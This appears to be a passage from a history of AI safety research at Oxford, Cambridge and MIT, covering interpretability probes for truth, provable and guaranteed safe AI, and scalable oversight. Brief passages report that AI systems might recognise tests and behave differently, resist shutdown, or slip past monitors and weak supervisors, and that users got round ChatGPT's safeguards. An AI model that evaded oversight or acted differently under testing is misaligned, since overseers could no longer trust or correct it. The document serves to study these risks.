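The best-known product of this period was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which grew out of a workshop the institute held the year before. Miles Brundage of the institute and Shahar Avin of CSER were its first two authors, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author. It dealt with people who use AI to do harm, while most of the institute's work concerned systems that might cause harm without human malice. It grouped threats into digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (such as propaganda and surveillance). It urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing and to work more closely with policymakers.

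This advice was awkward for academics, whose careers depend on publishing. Bostrom had examined a similar dilemma in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development. Open publication lets more people check and improve a system, but it also gives knowledge to people who would misuse it.

### Training people outside a computer science department

Russell could take on doctoral students in computer science to work on assistance games. The Oxford institute had no such supply of students, and it had often found job applicants too narrowly focused and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's.

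In 2018 the institute began offering young researchers two ways to join its work. The Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn and contribute. The doctoral scholarships gave students money and a community of people working on related questions, while they kept a supervisor and a degree programme in their own departments. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million that year, and just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors.

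The scholarship was the safer choice for someone who wanted an academic career, because it led to a recognised degree. The Scholars Programme gave more freedom to people who had not yet chosen a subject, but scholars who wanted to do technical work presumably still had to learn machine learning from collaborators or elsewhere. People on both routes relied on the institute's senior researchers for advice, and the number of senior researchers began to fall after the philosophy faculty froze hiring in 2020.

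### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The governance programme left Oxford University in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre dates the start of its work to 2016, a year before Dafoe arrived, and moved from Oxford to London in 2025. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, was previously part of the programme at the institute.

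The Centre for the Governance of AI advises governments and companies on current decisions. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its researchers contributed to the first international report on AI risks and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also study computing power, which governments can regulate more easily than data or algorithms because officials can detect and count advanced chips, which only a few companies make. They warn that careless regulation of computing power could harm privacy and concentrate control.

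They have also studied "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One example, developed with Britain's AI Security Institute, is the argument that a model is safe to release because it is not good enough at hacking to add much risk. This argument fails once the model becomes good at hacking, and the company then has to show that its safeguards work.

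Training remains a large part of the centre's work. Fellows spend three months on a research project with a supervisor, whereas the institute's training had lasted two years. The centre took 36 fellows in 2024, 50% more than in 2023. Applications rose from 670 to 9,700 over the same period, or about 270 for each place. In a survey of former fellows, respondents estimated on average that the programme had advanced their careers by a year. The centre had no comparison group of rejected applicants, some of whom might have advanced just as quickly without the programme.

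## Cambridge from 2016: a broad agenda across the humanities and sciences

By the end of 2016 Cambridge had two centres with overlapping staff. CSER studied threats that might wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, including AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studied only AI, but its researchers worked on a very wide range of questions about it.

### What each centre studied

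Stephen Hawking opened the Leverhulme centre that October. The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016) prints his speech, in which he worried about autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and a machine whose will conflicts with ours. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists six of the centre's first projects, on value alignment, kinds of intelligence, autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, the values built into the science of intelligence, and whether AI systems could be agents or persons. Price later counted ten, including one on democracy and one on the stories people tell about AI.

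According to Leverhulme CFI's *Completed Projects*, the researchers on agents and persons looked for lessons in existing non-human agents, such as corporations and nations. A company can sign a contract and be sued for breaking it, although nobody thinks it feels pain. Lawyers therefore already treat some non-humans as agents for some purposes but not others, and might do the same with machines. The autonomous weapons project began from the idea that armies have a strong reason to fund advanced AI, so rules on weapons could also affect how AI develops more broadly.

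CSER's work extends well beyond AI. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a profile by CSaP, the university's science and policy centre, lists two of its projects as Managing Extreme Technological Risk and Extreme Risks and the Global Environment. CSER's staff have included an infectious disease epidemiologist and a volcano specialist, Lara Mani. In 2021 Mani and colleagues argued that a moderate eruption could become a global problem if it happened near busy shipping lanes or undersea communication cables. Researchers had concentrated on the size of eruptions and paid less attention to what was nearby.

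Unfair hiring software is therefore a natural subject for the Leverhulme centre, while engineered viruses belong to CSER's work. Both centres study AI that could do enormous harm, and they run a joint programme on it, AI: Futures and Responsibility. The programme studies how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects, looks for ways to influence those effects, and works with governments and companies to put its ideas into practice.

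### What became of the value alignment project

Among the Leverhulme centre's first projects, value alignment was the closest to the books by Bostrom and Russell. According to Leverhulme CFI's *Value alignment problem*, teams at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Russell's centre in Berkeley led it, rather than Cambridge, and the Oxford team gave "interruptible" and "active" agents as examples of technical work.

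Orseau and Armstrong published their paper on interruptible agents in June 2016, four months before the Leverhulme centre opened, so the centre can hardly take credit for it. In active reinforcement learning, an agent has to give something up to find out what reward it has earned. Most reinforcement learning assumes the agent gets this information automatically, but sometimes a person has to inspect the work to provide it.

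Suppose a robot can do job A, which is always worth 0.5 a day, or job B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 every day or 1 every day. A person can inspect the robot's work on job B to find out which, but an inspection subtracts 2 from the robot's total. If the robot does job B once, has the work inspected and then sticks with the better job, it can expect 0.75 a day from then on instead of 0.5. This adds 1 over five days, which is less than the inspection subtracts, but 4.75 over twenty days. The robot should therefore ask for a person's judgement early, when the answer will affect many later choices, and not when few days remain.

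The project's technical work came from partners who were already doing such work. At Berkeley, Leverhulme money went to a group that was already developing assistance games with several other grants, so it is hard to tell which grant paid for what. The centre now lists value alignment, policy and autonomous weapons among its completed projects. Several of the Cambridge academics who led early projects finished in March 2020.

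Leverhulme CFI later reorganised its research into five programmes, none of them mainly about technical alignment. The closest is the programme on futures and responsibility, which aims to understand how long-term AI development can be "demonstrably safe". Bostrom's institute closed in 2024, and when Leverhulme CFI advertised for an executive director to start in January 2026, it mentioned only Imperial and Berkeley as outside partners. Cambridge's technical alignment research developed mainly in its engineering department.

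### Testing AI with animal experiments

By contrast, the centre's own people led technical research in the "kinds of intelligence" project. Its best-known result is Animal-AI, a set of tests borrowed from psychologists who study animals. Matthew Crosby, Marta Halina, Murray Shanahan and colleagues at Imperial and Cambridge released it in 2019.

A crow can't follow spoken instructions, so a psychologist has to design an experiment, usually with food as the reward, that the crow will pass only if it has the ability in question. The psychologist also has to rule out simpler explanations. If the food is always on the left, a crow that prefers the left will pass without having the ability, so the food has to change sides.

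Animal-AI recreates such experiments in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, boxes and simple physics. The player sees the arena from its own position and can move forwards or backwards and turn. It gains points by reaching green balls, which stand for food, and loses them by touching red ones or entering dangerous areas. It also gradually loses points as time passes.

In the 2019 competition, teams could train their agents on any arrangement of these objects but could not see the tests, so an agent that had memorised particular layouts would do badly. The 900 tests were divided into ten groups, ranging from simply fetching food to reasoning about cause and effect. Even the best entries passed fewer than half of the tests.

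In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris, Lucy Cheke and others in the group gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared the children's results with those of 30 AI agents, including the competition's two highest scorers.

| Kind of test | What the player has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic navigation | Reach food | Children and AI agents did about equally well |
| Detour | Go round a barrier, even if this means first moving away from the food | AI agents did much worse |
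| Spatial elimination | Work out where the food must be from the places where it isn't | AI agents did much worse |
| Object permanence | Look for food that has gone out of sight | AI agents did much worse |
| Tool use | Use another object to get at the food | Both did badly |

The first row shows that the agents could steer as well as the children, so clumsy steering doesn't explain why the agents failed to go round a wall. But the children had spent years walking round furniture and looking for lost toys, while the agents knew only the arena, so the comparison shows which abilities the agents lacked, not that their type of learning could never acquire them. We learn little from the tool-use tests about how the children and agents differ, because nearly all of them failed.

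In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues at Cambridge tested language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the arena, showing them pictures of it and letting them reply with movement commands. Without special training, the models solved some of the tests, though children did better. AI companies have released much stronger models since, so the result only shows what the models of 2024 could do.

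This work doesn't make a machine safer by itself, but it matters for safety because many arguments that a system is safe depend on what the system can't do, as in the safety case for a model that is poor at hacking. Such an argument needs a test that measures the ability rather than familiarity with the questions. TruthfulQA, as we saw, often failed to do this. Keeping tests secret helps, but the group later published Animal-AI's, so a team could now train a system on them.

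### Why talk of a race might be dangerous

Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, was the Leverhulme centre's first executive director. In a short paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER argued that describing AI development as a race, as politicians and companies had begun to do, is risky even if nobody is really racing. The paper shared a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics with a paper on making a learning system's decisions visible (AIES, *Best Paper Award*, 2018).

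They distinguish the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of the race itself. Officials who believe they are in a race have less patience for discussing risks with the other side, and their fear can start the race they describe. Competitors in an actual race have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the chance of conflict rises. A victory could also be dangerous, because the winner might gain great power over everyone else.

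A well-known example of the first step comes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built more missiles. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles and that the Americans were ahead.

The Oxford race model can show how talk alone might do this. Take the version in which the winner gives two-fifths of the prize to the loser and a team that skips its safety work has a 30 per cent chance of disaster. What a team can expect depends on what its rival does:

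| | Rival takes care | Rival skips safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Team takes care | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Team skips safety work | 0.42 | 0.35 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival is skipping its safety work, taking care is better as long as

0.50(1 − *p*) + 0.28*p* > 0.42(1 − *p*) + 0.35*p*,

which is true when *p* is below 8/15, or about 53 per cent. Suppose each team puts *p* at 25 per cent. Both take care and each can expect 0.50. Then a run of speeches about a race persuades both that *p* is 75 per cent. Now both skip their safety work and each can expect only 0.35, although neither the technology nor the size of the prize has changed. Each team will also find, if it looks, that its suspicion was correct.

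The obvious objection is that a team does need to know whether its rival is skipping safety work, and the same table supports it. If the rival is, a careful team gets 0.28 when it could have had 0.35. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI and companies' rivalry over a small number of skilled researchers. They wanted researchers to think about their own part in this and to find ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

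How far this could work depends on whether the talk causes the competition or mostly follows it. The 2018 paper makes an argument and does not measure this. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since worked on a study of where the talk came from. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of his co-authors, technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. This is good evidence that the companies found the idea useful, but weaker evidence that they changed American policy, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China. The idea was still current in June 2026, when another part of the university, the Bennett School, published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays against it.

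### Joining near-term and long-term concerns

By the late 2010s, people who worked on AI's effects had largely split into two groups. One studied existing problems, such as biased algorithms, the loss of privacy and accidents with self-driving cars. The other studied what might happen if machines came to exceed human abilities. The Leverhulme centre employed both kinds of researcher, so the split caused it practical as well as intellectual problems.

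In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with its long-term risks had good reasons to take each other's work seriously. Those concerned with long-term risks should care about present policy, because the research directions, rules and working relationships settled on now could affect what happens later. Long-term work on forecasting and contingencies could in turn help those who deal with present harms.

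Suppose a country makes companies let independent inspectors check their applicant-screening software for discrimination. The country would then have trained inspectors, a legal right of access and some experience of what companies try to hide, all of which it would want if it ever had to inspect a far more capable system. The benefit depends on the two systems having enough in common. Comparing the success rates of male and female applicants, for example, does not teach an inspector how to find out whether a machine is concealing its plans.

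"Near-term" and "long-term" are also poor labels, since they mix up when a harm might occur with how certain and how bad it would be. Autonomous weapons already exist, but some of the harm they could do is both extreme and uncertain. Someone who expects human-level AI within five years considers superintelligence a near-term problem.

*Bridging the gap*, a later paper on the same division, proposed an idea from legal theory, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling their disagreement about why. A campaigner against discrimination and a researcher who fears human extinction could both support inspections for their own reasons. The agreement would not help them decide which software to inspect first if there were money for only one team of inspectors, because that choice would depend on their reasons. The argument for joining the two concerns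 is therefore strongest for general measures, such as giving regulators technical staff, and much weaker when the groups compete for the same grant.

### One institute for three centres

In November 2023 the university brought its three centres together in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and Cave became the institute's director. The newest of the three, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, builds AI systems. Its director, the language-technology researcher Anna Korhonen, wanted AI development to be informed by people trained in the humanities and social sciences, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. The centre's projects included software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes, and language technology for about a thousand languages.

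The university placed the institute in its School of Arts and Humanities, so the institute's computer scientists work beside philosophers and historians in a school with few other computer scientists.

Teaching had started before the merger. In 2023 the Leverhulme centre's master's in AI ethics and society, which the university called the first British master's degree in the ethics of AI, was entering its fourth year. It attracted working professionals, including lawyers, journalists, artists and staff from technology companies and the health service. A second Leverhulme course, an MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, had just begun. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI now offers its own master's and doctoral programmes, designed to combine technical training with ethics.

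In October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members, two for each centre, all of whom were to teach that academic year:

| Centre | New assistant professor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| CSER | Charlotte Hammer | Health security and infectious disease |
| CSER | Alexandru Marcoci | AI's effects on social and democratic institutions |
| Leverhulme centre | Dorian Peters | Ethical design, especially for health and wellbeing |
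| Leverhulme centre | Lucius Caviola | The social science of AI and the psychology of moral decisions |
| Centre for Human-Inspired AI | Ariel Goldstein | Cognitive science and AI |
| Centre for Human-Inspired AI | Umang Bhatt | Trustworthy AI |

Bhatt, who works on making AI systems transparent, fair and accountable, is the closest to technical safety research. None of the six was appointed specifically to work on alignment, which is unsurprising given what the master's courses teach.

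### After the Leverhulme grant

When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the Leverhulme award in 2015, he wrote that the centre would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of it. The tenth anniversary of the centre's opening passed in October 2026. At the time of writing, the centre has only just continued past its founding grant, and no single donor is known to have replaced the Trust on the same scale.

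Teaching has become a larger part of its work instead. At the end of 2025 the centre advertised for a temporary executive director. The duties listed in C2D3's notice, *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, included fundraising and a "growing portfolio of teaching programmes". Student fees are a steadier income than grants, but lecturers who spend more time on courses have less for research.

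Rachel Adams became the centre's executive director in January 2026, working three days a week for a one-year term that the university would have to extend for her to stay longer. She founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fairer access to AI and fairer rules for it. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Dr Rachel Adams*, she took over so that Cave, who remains academic director, could help run the whole institute, a job he now shares with Korhonen.

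CSER's leadership has been less settled. By late 2024, little more than a year into his five-year term as director, the historian Matthew Connelly was leaving for a post at Columbia University. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* offered his successor an initial one-year term, to allow time to make the case for a permanent position. The political scientist S. M. Amadae, who studies nuclear war and how societies govern catastrophic risks, came from Helsinki in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in June 2026, after the initial year had ended.

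In May 2026 the institute listed 53 people, 27 of them academic staff. This is more than Bostrom's institute had at its height, but they are spread across three centres and work on AI ethics, engineering, epidemiology and much else. On 5 November 2026 the newest centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, announced a three-year agreement with a science and policy centre at Caltech for joint research and student exchanges (CHIA, 2026).

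## MIT from 2017: from physics to interpretability and provable safety

When *Life 3.0* came out in 2017, Tegmark chaired the Future of Life Institute, which had distributed Musk's grants. At MIT he had only his own laboratory in the physics department. He never turned it into a centre, but he changed what he and his students worked on, starting with a problem familiar to physicists.

### Finding the formula behind a table of numbers

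Johannes Kepler failed about forty times to fit the data on Mars before he discovered that its orbit was an ellipse. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) tried to automate this kind of work, known as symbolic regression, which means finding the formula that produced a table of numbers.

The obvious method, trying every formula in order of length, soon takes too long. The formula for momentum in Einstein's theory of relativity has 14 symbols in the program's notation. An alphabet of 15 symbols allows 15¹⁴, or about 29 quadrillion, strings of that length. A computer testing a million a second would need more than 900 years to test them all.

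AI Feynman therefore starts by making the problem smaller. Suppose the table lists the gravitational force between two bodies, along with the gravitational constant, the two masses and the three coordinates of each body. The program then works through these steps:

1. Both sides of a physics formula must have the same units, so the program can replace the nine variables with six ratios that have no units, such as one mass divided by the other.
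2. It trains a neural network on the table, so that it can estimate the answer for combinations the table doesn't contain.
3. It uses the network to look for symmetries. If adding the same amount to two variables never changes the answer, only their difference matters, and one variable can replace the two. This happens twice here and leaves four variables.
4. It checks whether the formula splits into parts with no variables in common. In this case the ratio of the masses separates from the distances.
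5. It solves the two small problems that remain by fitting polynomials.

The program uses a short calculation to check whether the hidden formula *f* splits into factors. If *f* is *x*²*y*, then *f*(*x*, 3) × *f*(2, *y*) / *f*(2, 3) = 3*x*² × 4*y* / 12, which is *x*²*y* again for every *x* and *y*. The same calculation fails for *x* + *y*, so the program does not try to split that formula into factors.

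Udrescu and Tegmark tried the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all of them, while the best publicly available software had found 71. On a harder set of physics formulas the success rate rose from 15 to 90 per cent. They generated the tables from known physics formulas, which are unusually tidy, so the test gives little evidence of how the program would perform on data with no simple law behind them.

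In this work the neural network was only a tool for studying the data, but it had learned symmetries that nobody had told it about, and the program could find them by testing the network. In a 2018 conference talk, "Intelligible Intelligence", Tegmark had already argued for AI that people can understand. His group increasingly studied the networks themselves, working in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it.

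### What changes when a network stops memorising

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI trained small networks to do arithmetic. One network answered its training problems almost perfectly after about a thousand steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on problems it had not seen. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, including Tegmark, offered an explanation of grokking in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). They studied a network that learns addition by giving each number a position in space, adding the positions of the two numbers and converting the total into an answer. If the positions are evenly spaced along a line, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 give the same total, so the network needs only one rule for both. Having learned from those two examples that this total means 7, it can also answer 1 + 6. A network that has only memorised its examples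 has number positions scattered irregularly and can't do this.

The researchers measured how regular the arrangement was and found that this closely tracked the network's accuracy on new sums. In a small version of the task, their theory predicted that a regular arrangement would emerge once training covered about 40 per cent of all the sums, and experiments matched this prediction. Depending on the training settings, a network could generalise almost at once or never.

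In arithmetic that wraps round, the numbers form a circle, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks can do such sums with different algorithms and still give the same answers. In the "clock" method, the network adds angles. The hour 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so the total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. In the "pizza" method, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which for 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°. The midpoint for 1 + 1, which also equals 2, lies directly opposite, at 30°, so the network learns to give the same answer for opposite slices of the circle. This fails for two numbers on opposite sides, such as 12 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre, so networks use several circles with different spacing.

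Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for the clock method in three medium-sized language models. According to their *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line that rises with the number and circles that repeat, for instance every ten. The models appear to add two numbers by combining their helices. This was a good sign for the earlier work, since findings about toy networks might not have carried over to real ones. But addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers know in advance what a good algorithm looks like.

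### Places, dates and truth inside language models

When a language model reads text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict something about the text. The researcher chooses the weights using some examples and tests them on others. Because the probe does very little calculation itself, a good prediction suggests that the activations already contained the information in a simple form.

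Gurnee and Tegmark used such probes in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama 2 models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures and artworks, as well as news headlines, and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With the largest model, the probes scored about 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the dates of historical figures, but only about 0.46 for places in New York City. More flexible probes did barely better, so the information was mostly encoded linearly. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that responded to location or date.

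When they left a whole country out of the training, the probe did worse on places there. It tended to arrange them correctly relative to one another but put the group in the wrong part of the map. Some of the model's apparent world map therefore comes from the probe, which learns to convert the model's own coordinates into latitude and longitude. The experiment also can't show that the model uses these coordinates when it answers a question.

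In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark studied how language models represent truth. They wrote lists of simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and recorded the model's activations at the end of each one. The activations for true and false statements formed separate clusters. To find a direction between the clusters, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. If each activation had only two numbers, true statements might average (5, 2) and false ones (1, 2). The difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would matter, and a new statement at (4.5, 7) would count as true.

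A probe trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", also sorted Spanish translations into true and false almost perfectly. Marks and Tegmark then added the direction to a model's activations while it processed a false statement, and the model became more likely to label the statement true. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the direction affects the model's output. However, all the statements were uncontroversial, so the method can't separate what is true from what most people believe. This matters because models that learn from human writing repeat popular errors, as TruthfulQA had shown.

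Negation caused another difficulty. A probe trained on plain statements often failed on ones such as "Paris is not in Italy". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained why in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found a direction *g* that separates true from false in all their statements, and a second direction *p* that does so for plain statements but is reversed for negated ones. A plain statement's truth therefore shifts the activations by *g* + *p*, and a negated statement's truth shifts them by *g* − *p*. A probe trained on plain statements learns *g* + *p*. On negated statements it picks up

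(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = |*g*|² − |*p*|²,

which is zero when the two directions are equally strong. The probe then does no better than a coin toss, and if *p* is stronger it gets negated statements the wrong way round. Training on both kinds of statement cancels *p*, as Marks and Tegmark had found when they trained on statements together with their opposites. With this correction, Bürger and colleagues' classifier was right about simple statements 94 per cent of the time. But researchers could correct for negation only because they had thought to test it, and a probe meant to catch a lying AI system might fail in some way that nobody has tested.

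More elaborate methods have not clearly solved this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues in Tegmark's group tested sparse autoencoders, a popular technique that breaks activations down into thousands of features, which people can often name. Across 113 datasets, they did not consistently improve on simple probes.

### Replacing the network with code that carries a proof

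Tegmark was by then working on a more ambitious use of interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed using it to replace the most dangerous networks with ordinary software. Steve Omohundro had written early papers on why AI systems might resist being switched off. Their aim was provable safety, in which an AI system comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated safety requirement. It takes four steps:

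1. Train a neural network to discover a good way of doing the task.
2. Turn what it has learned into ordinary program code, either by having a language model write the code or by extracting it from the network.
3. Write a formal specification, an exact statement of what the code must and must not do. People would do this, with AI to help them find gaps.
4. Have an AI system find a proof that the code meets the specification, and check the proof with a simple, trusted program.

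Neural networks are good at learning because their behaviour changes smoothly as training adjusts them. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this advantage ends when training does, and that conventional code could then do the same job at the same speed. They acknowledge that this is controversial. Nobody has shown that such code can be written for a language model.

The proposal is more convincing about checking proofs. Finding a proof means searching an enormous number of possibilities, but checking one is mechanical, and a complete checker for one widely used proof system takes about 300 lines of code. So people would not have to trust the AI system that found the proof. Better search would also help. If a proof takes 40 steps with two choices at each, there are about a trillion candidates. An AI system that identifies the right halfway point reduces this to two searches of 20 steps, with about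 two million candidates in total.

In the last part of the plan, chips and other dangerous equipment would not run any program without a valid proof. If terrorists wanted an AI system to design a virus, the design program would reject any design without a safety proof, the machine that makes DNA would not make it, and the drones would not take off to spread it. Every manufacturer would have to follow the same standard, so the plan needs a great deal of international agreement as well as mathematics.

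The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). The claim rests on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that if a statement holds in every situation that fits a set of assumptions, it can be proved from those assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI system may find.

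The theorem supports a weaker claim. Suppose a description of a laboratory mentions a locked door but not what the door is made of. Nobody can prove from the description that a burglar will fail to kick the door in, because the description also fits a cardboard door. The real door may be steel. The lack of a proof shows that the description allows a failure, which may be impossible in the actual building. The argument is much stronger for a computer program, which people can describe completely.

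Tegmark and Omohundro also said that supporters of other approaches owed the public an explanation of how they would guarantee success. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied one such approach, which uses weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They measured the gap between systems with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent. When the supervisor was rated 400 points below the system it supervised, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debates, but only about 10 per cent of the time when the supervisor had to spot deliberately planted flaws in code. These figures come from language models playing games and are at most a rough guide, but they suggest that this approach is far from guaranteed to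 work.

### Extracting programs from 62 small networks

The second step of the plan, turning a network into code, was closest to the group's earlier research. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested it with a program they called MIPS on 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers, keeping a running total or predicting how an object moves under gravity.

For each task, MIPS trained small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running record called the hidden state. It looked for the smallest network that got every test answer right, simplified it, and then looked for whole numbers encoded in its hidden state. If a hidden state took the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, the gaps between them would all be multiples of 1.5. The values would equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network would be keeping track of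 those whole numbers. Finally, MIPS looked for short formulas connecting the whole numbers to the inputs and outputs, partly with the formula search from AI Feynman, and wrote them out as a Python program.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry digit. The extracted program works through the two numbers from the right. At each place it writes 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the two digits and the carry) are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two of them are. For 011 + 001, or 3 + 1, it writes 0 and carries 1 twice, then writes 1, which gives 100, or 4. This is ordinary addition with carrying, which the network had learned from examples. Michaud and colleagues then proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, using Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, though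 they had to do much of the proof by hand.

| | Tasks out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Solved by MIPS | 32 |
| Solved by GPT-4 Turbo | 30 |
| Solved by both | 19 |
| Solved by neither | 19 |

MIPS succeeded on 52 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write each program from a pair of example lists, solved about as many, but often different ones. The team left out any task that its networks could not learn perfectly, so the true success rate from start to finish is lower. MIPS failed on some tasks because the hidden states were too noisy, and on others, such as finding the most common number in a list, because the networks stored information as continuous quantities rather than whole numbers. The second problem is worrying for the larger plan, because language models have no obvious reason to store their knowledge as whole numbers. The networks were also tiny. The largest hidden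 state held 81 numbers, while each layer of a large language model produces thousands for every word.

Tegmark described the adder in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He called it a toy example but said it made it easier to defend his view that AGI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, as selling a drug without them already is. Such a rule needs separate support, since the adder shows only that the four steps can work on a very simple problem.

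### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, 17 researchers, including Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, combined this proposal with several related ones in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They no longer required the AI system itself to be ordinary code. It could be any kind of system, including a neural network that nobody understands, as long as three other parts could establish that its behaviour was safe.

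| Part | What it provides | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of what may happen if the system acts in a certain way | Traffic situations, including other road users, the weather and the car's own components |
| Safety specification | An exact statement of which outcomes are acceptable | A ranked set of driving rules, and a smaller core set for unfamiliar situations |
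| Verifier | A proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the chance that it doesn't | A limit on the probability of breaking each rule |

The three parts depend on each other. A verifier cannot check the rule "Don't hit anyone" without a model that includes people and predicts where the car will be in two seconds.

The group ranked the ways of building each part by how much safety they would give. The options for the world model range from having none, through a simulator nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. The ranking of verifiers has eleven levels, and only the top three give strong guarantees. Ordinary testing, including the test suites that AI companies run before releasing a model, is near the bottom.

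They argue against relying on tests because a test covers only the conditions in which it takes place. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate no longer holds if other drivers then learn that such cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

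A proof's weak point is that it applies to a model of the world and not directly to the world itself. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, with a model that is wrong one time in a million, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is 96 per cent over an hour but 42 per cent over a day.

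Writing the specification brings back the problem Russell started from. The paper suggests assistance games as one possible answer, with a proof that the machine benefits the person within the game, but acknowledges that the usual difficulties of learning from human behaviour would remain. Another answer is to specify only a few forbidden outcomes, which is far easier than specifying everything people want. But if designers use a measurable stand-in for harm, a capable system may find ways to cause harm that the stand-in misses.

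### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The oldest version of the main objection is about physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible because a proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physical theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This seems right, but the problem is harder for bodies, minds and societies, for which no theory is as accurate.

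Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the objection with engineering examples. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used proof-based tools to check the design of part of its landing computer. The proof did not cover dust, parachutes or a faulty transistor. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

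Biology is harder still, because proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. Dickson points out that in 2022 a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic said in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such a proof would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

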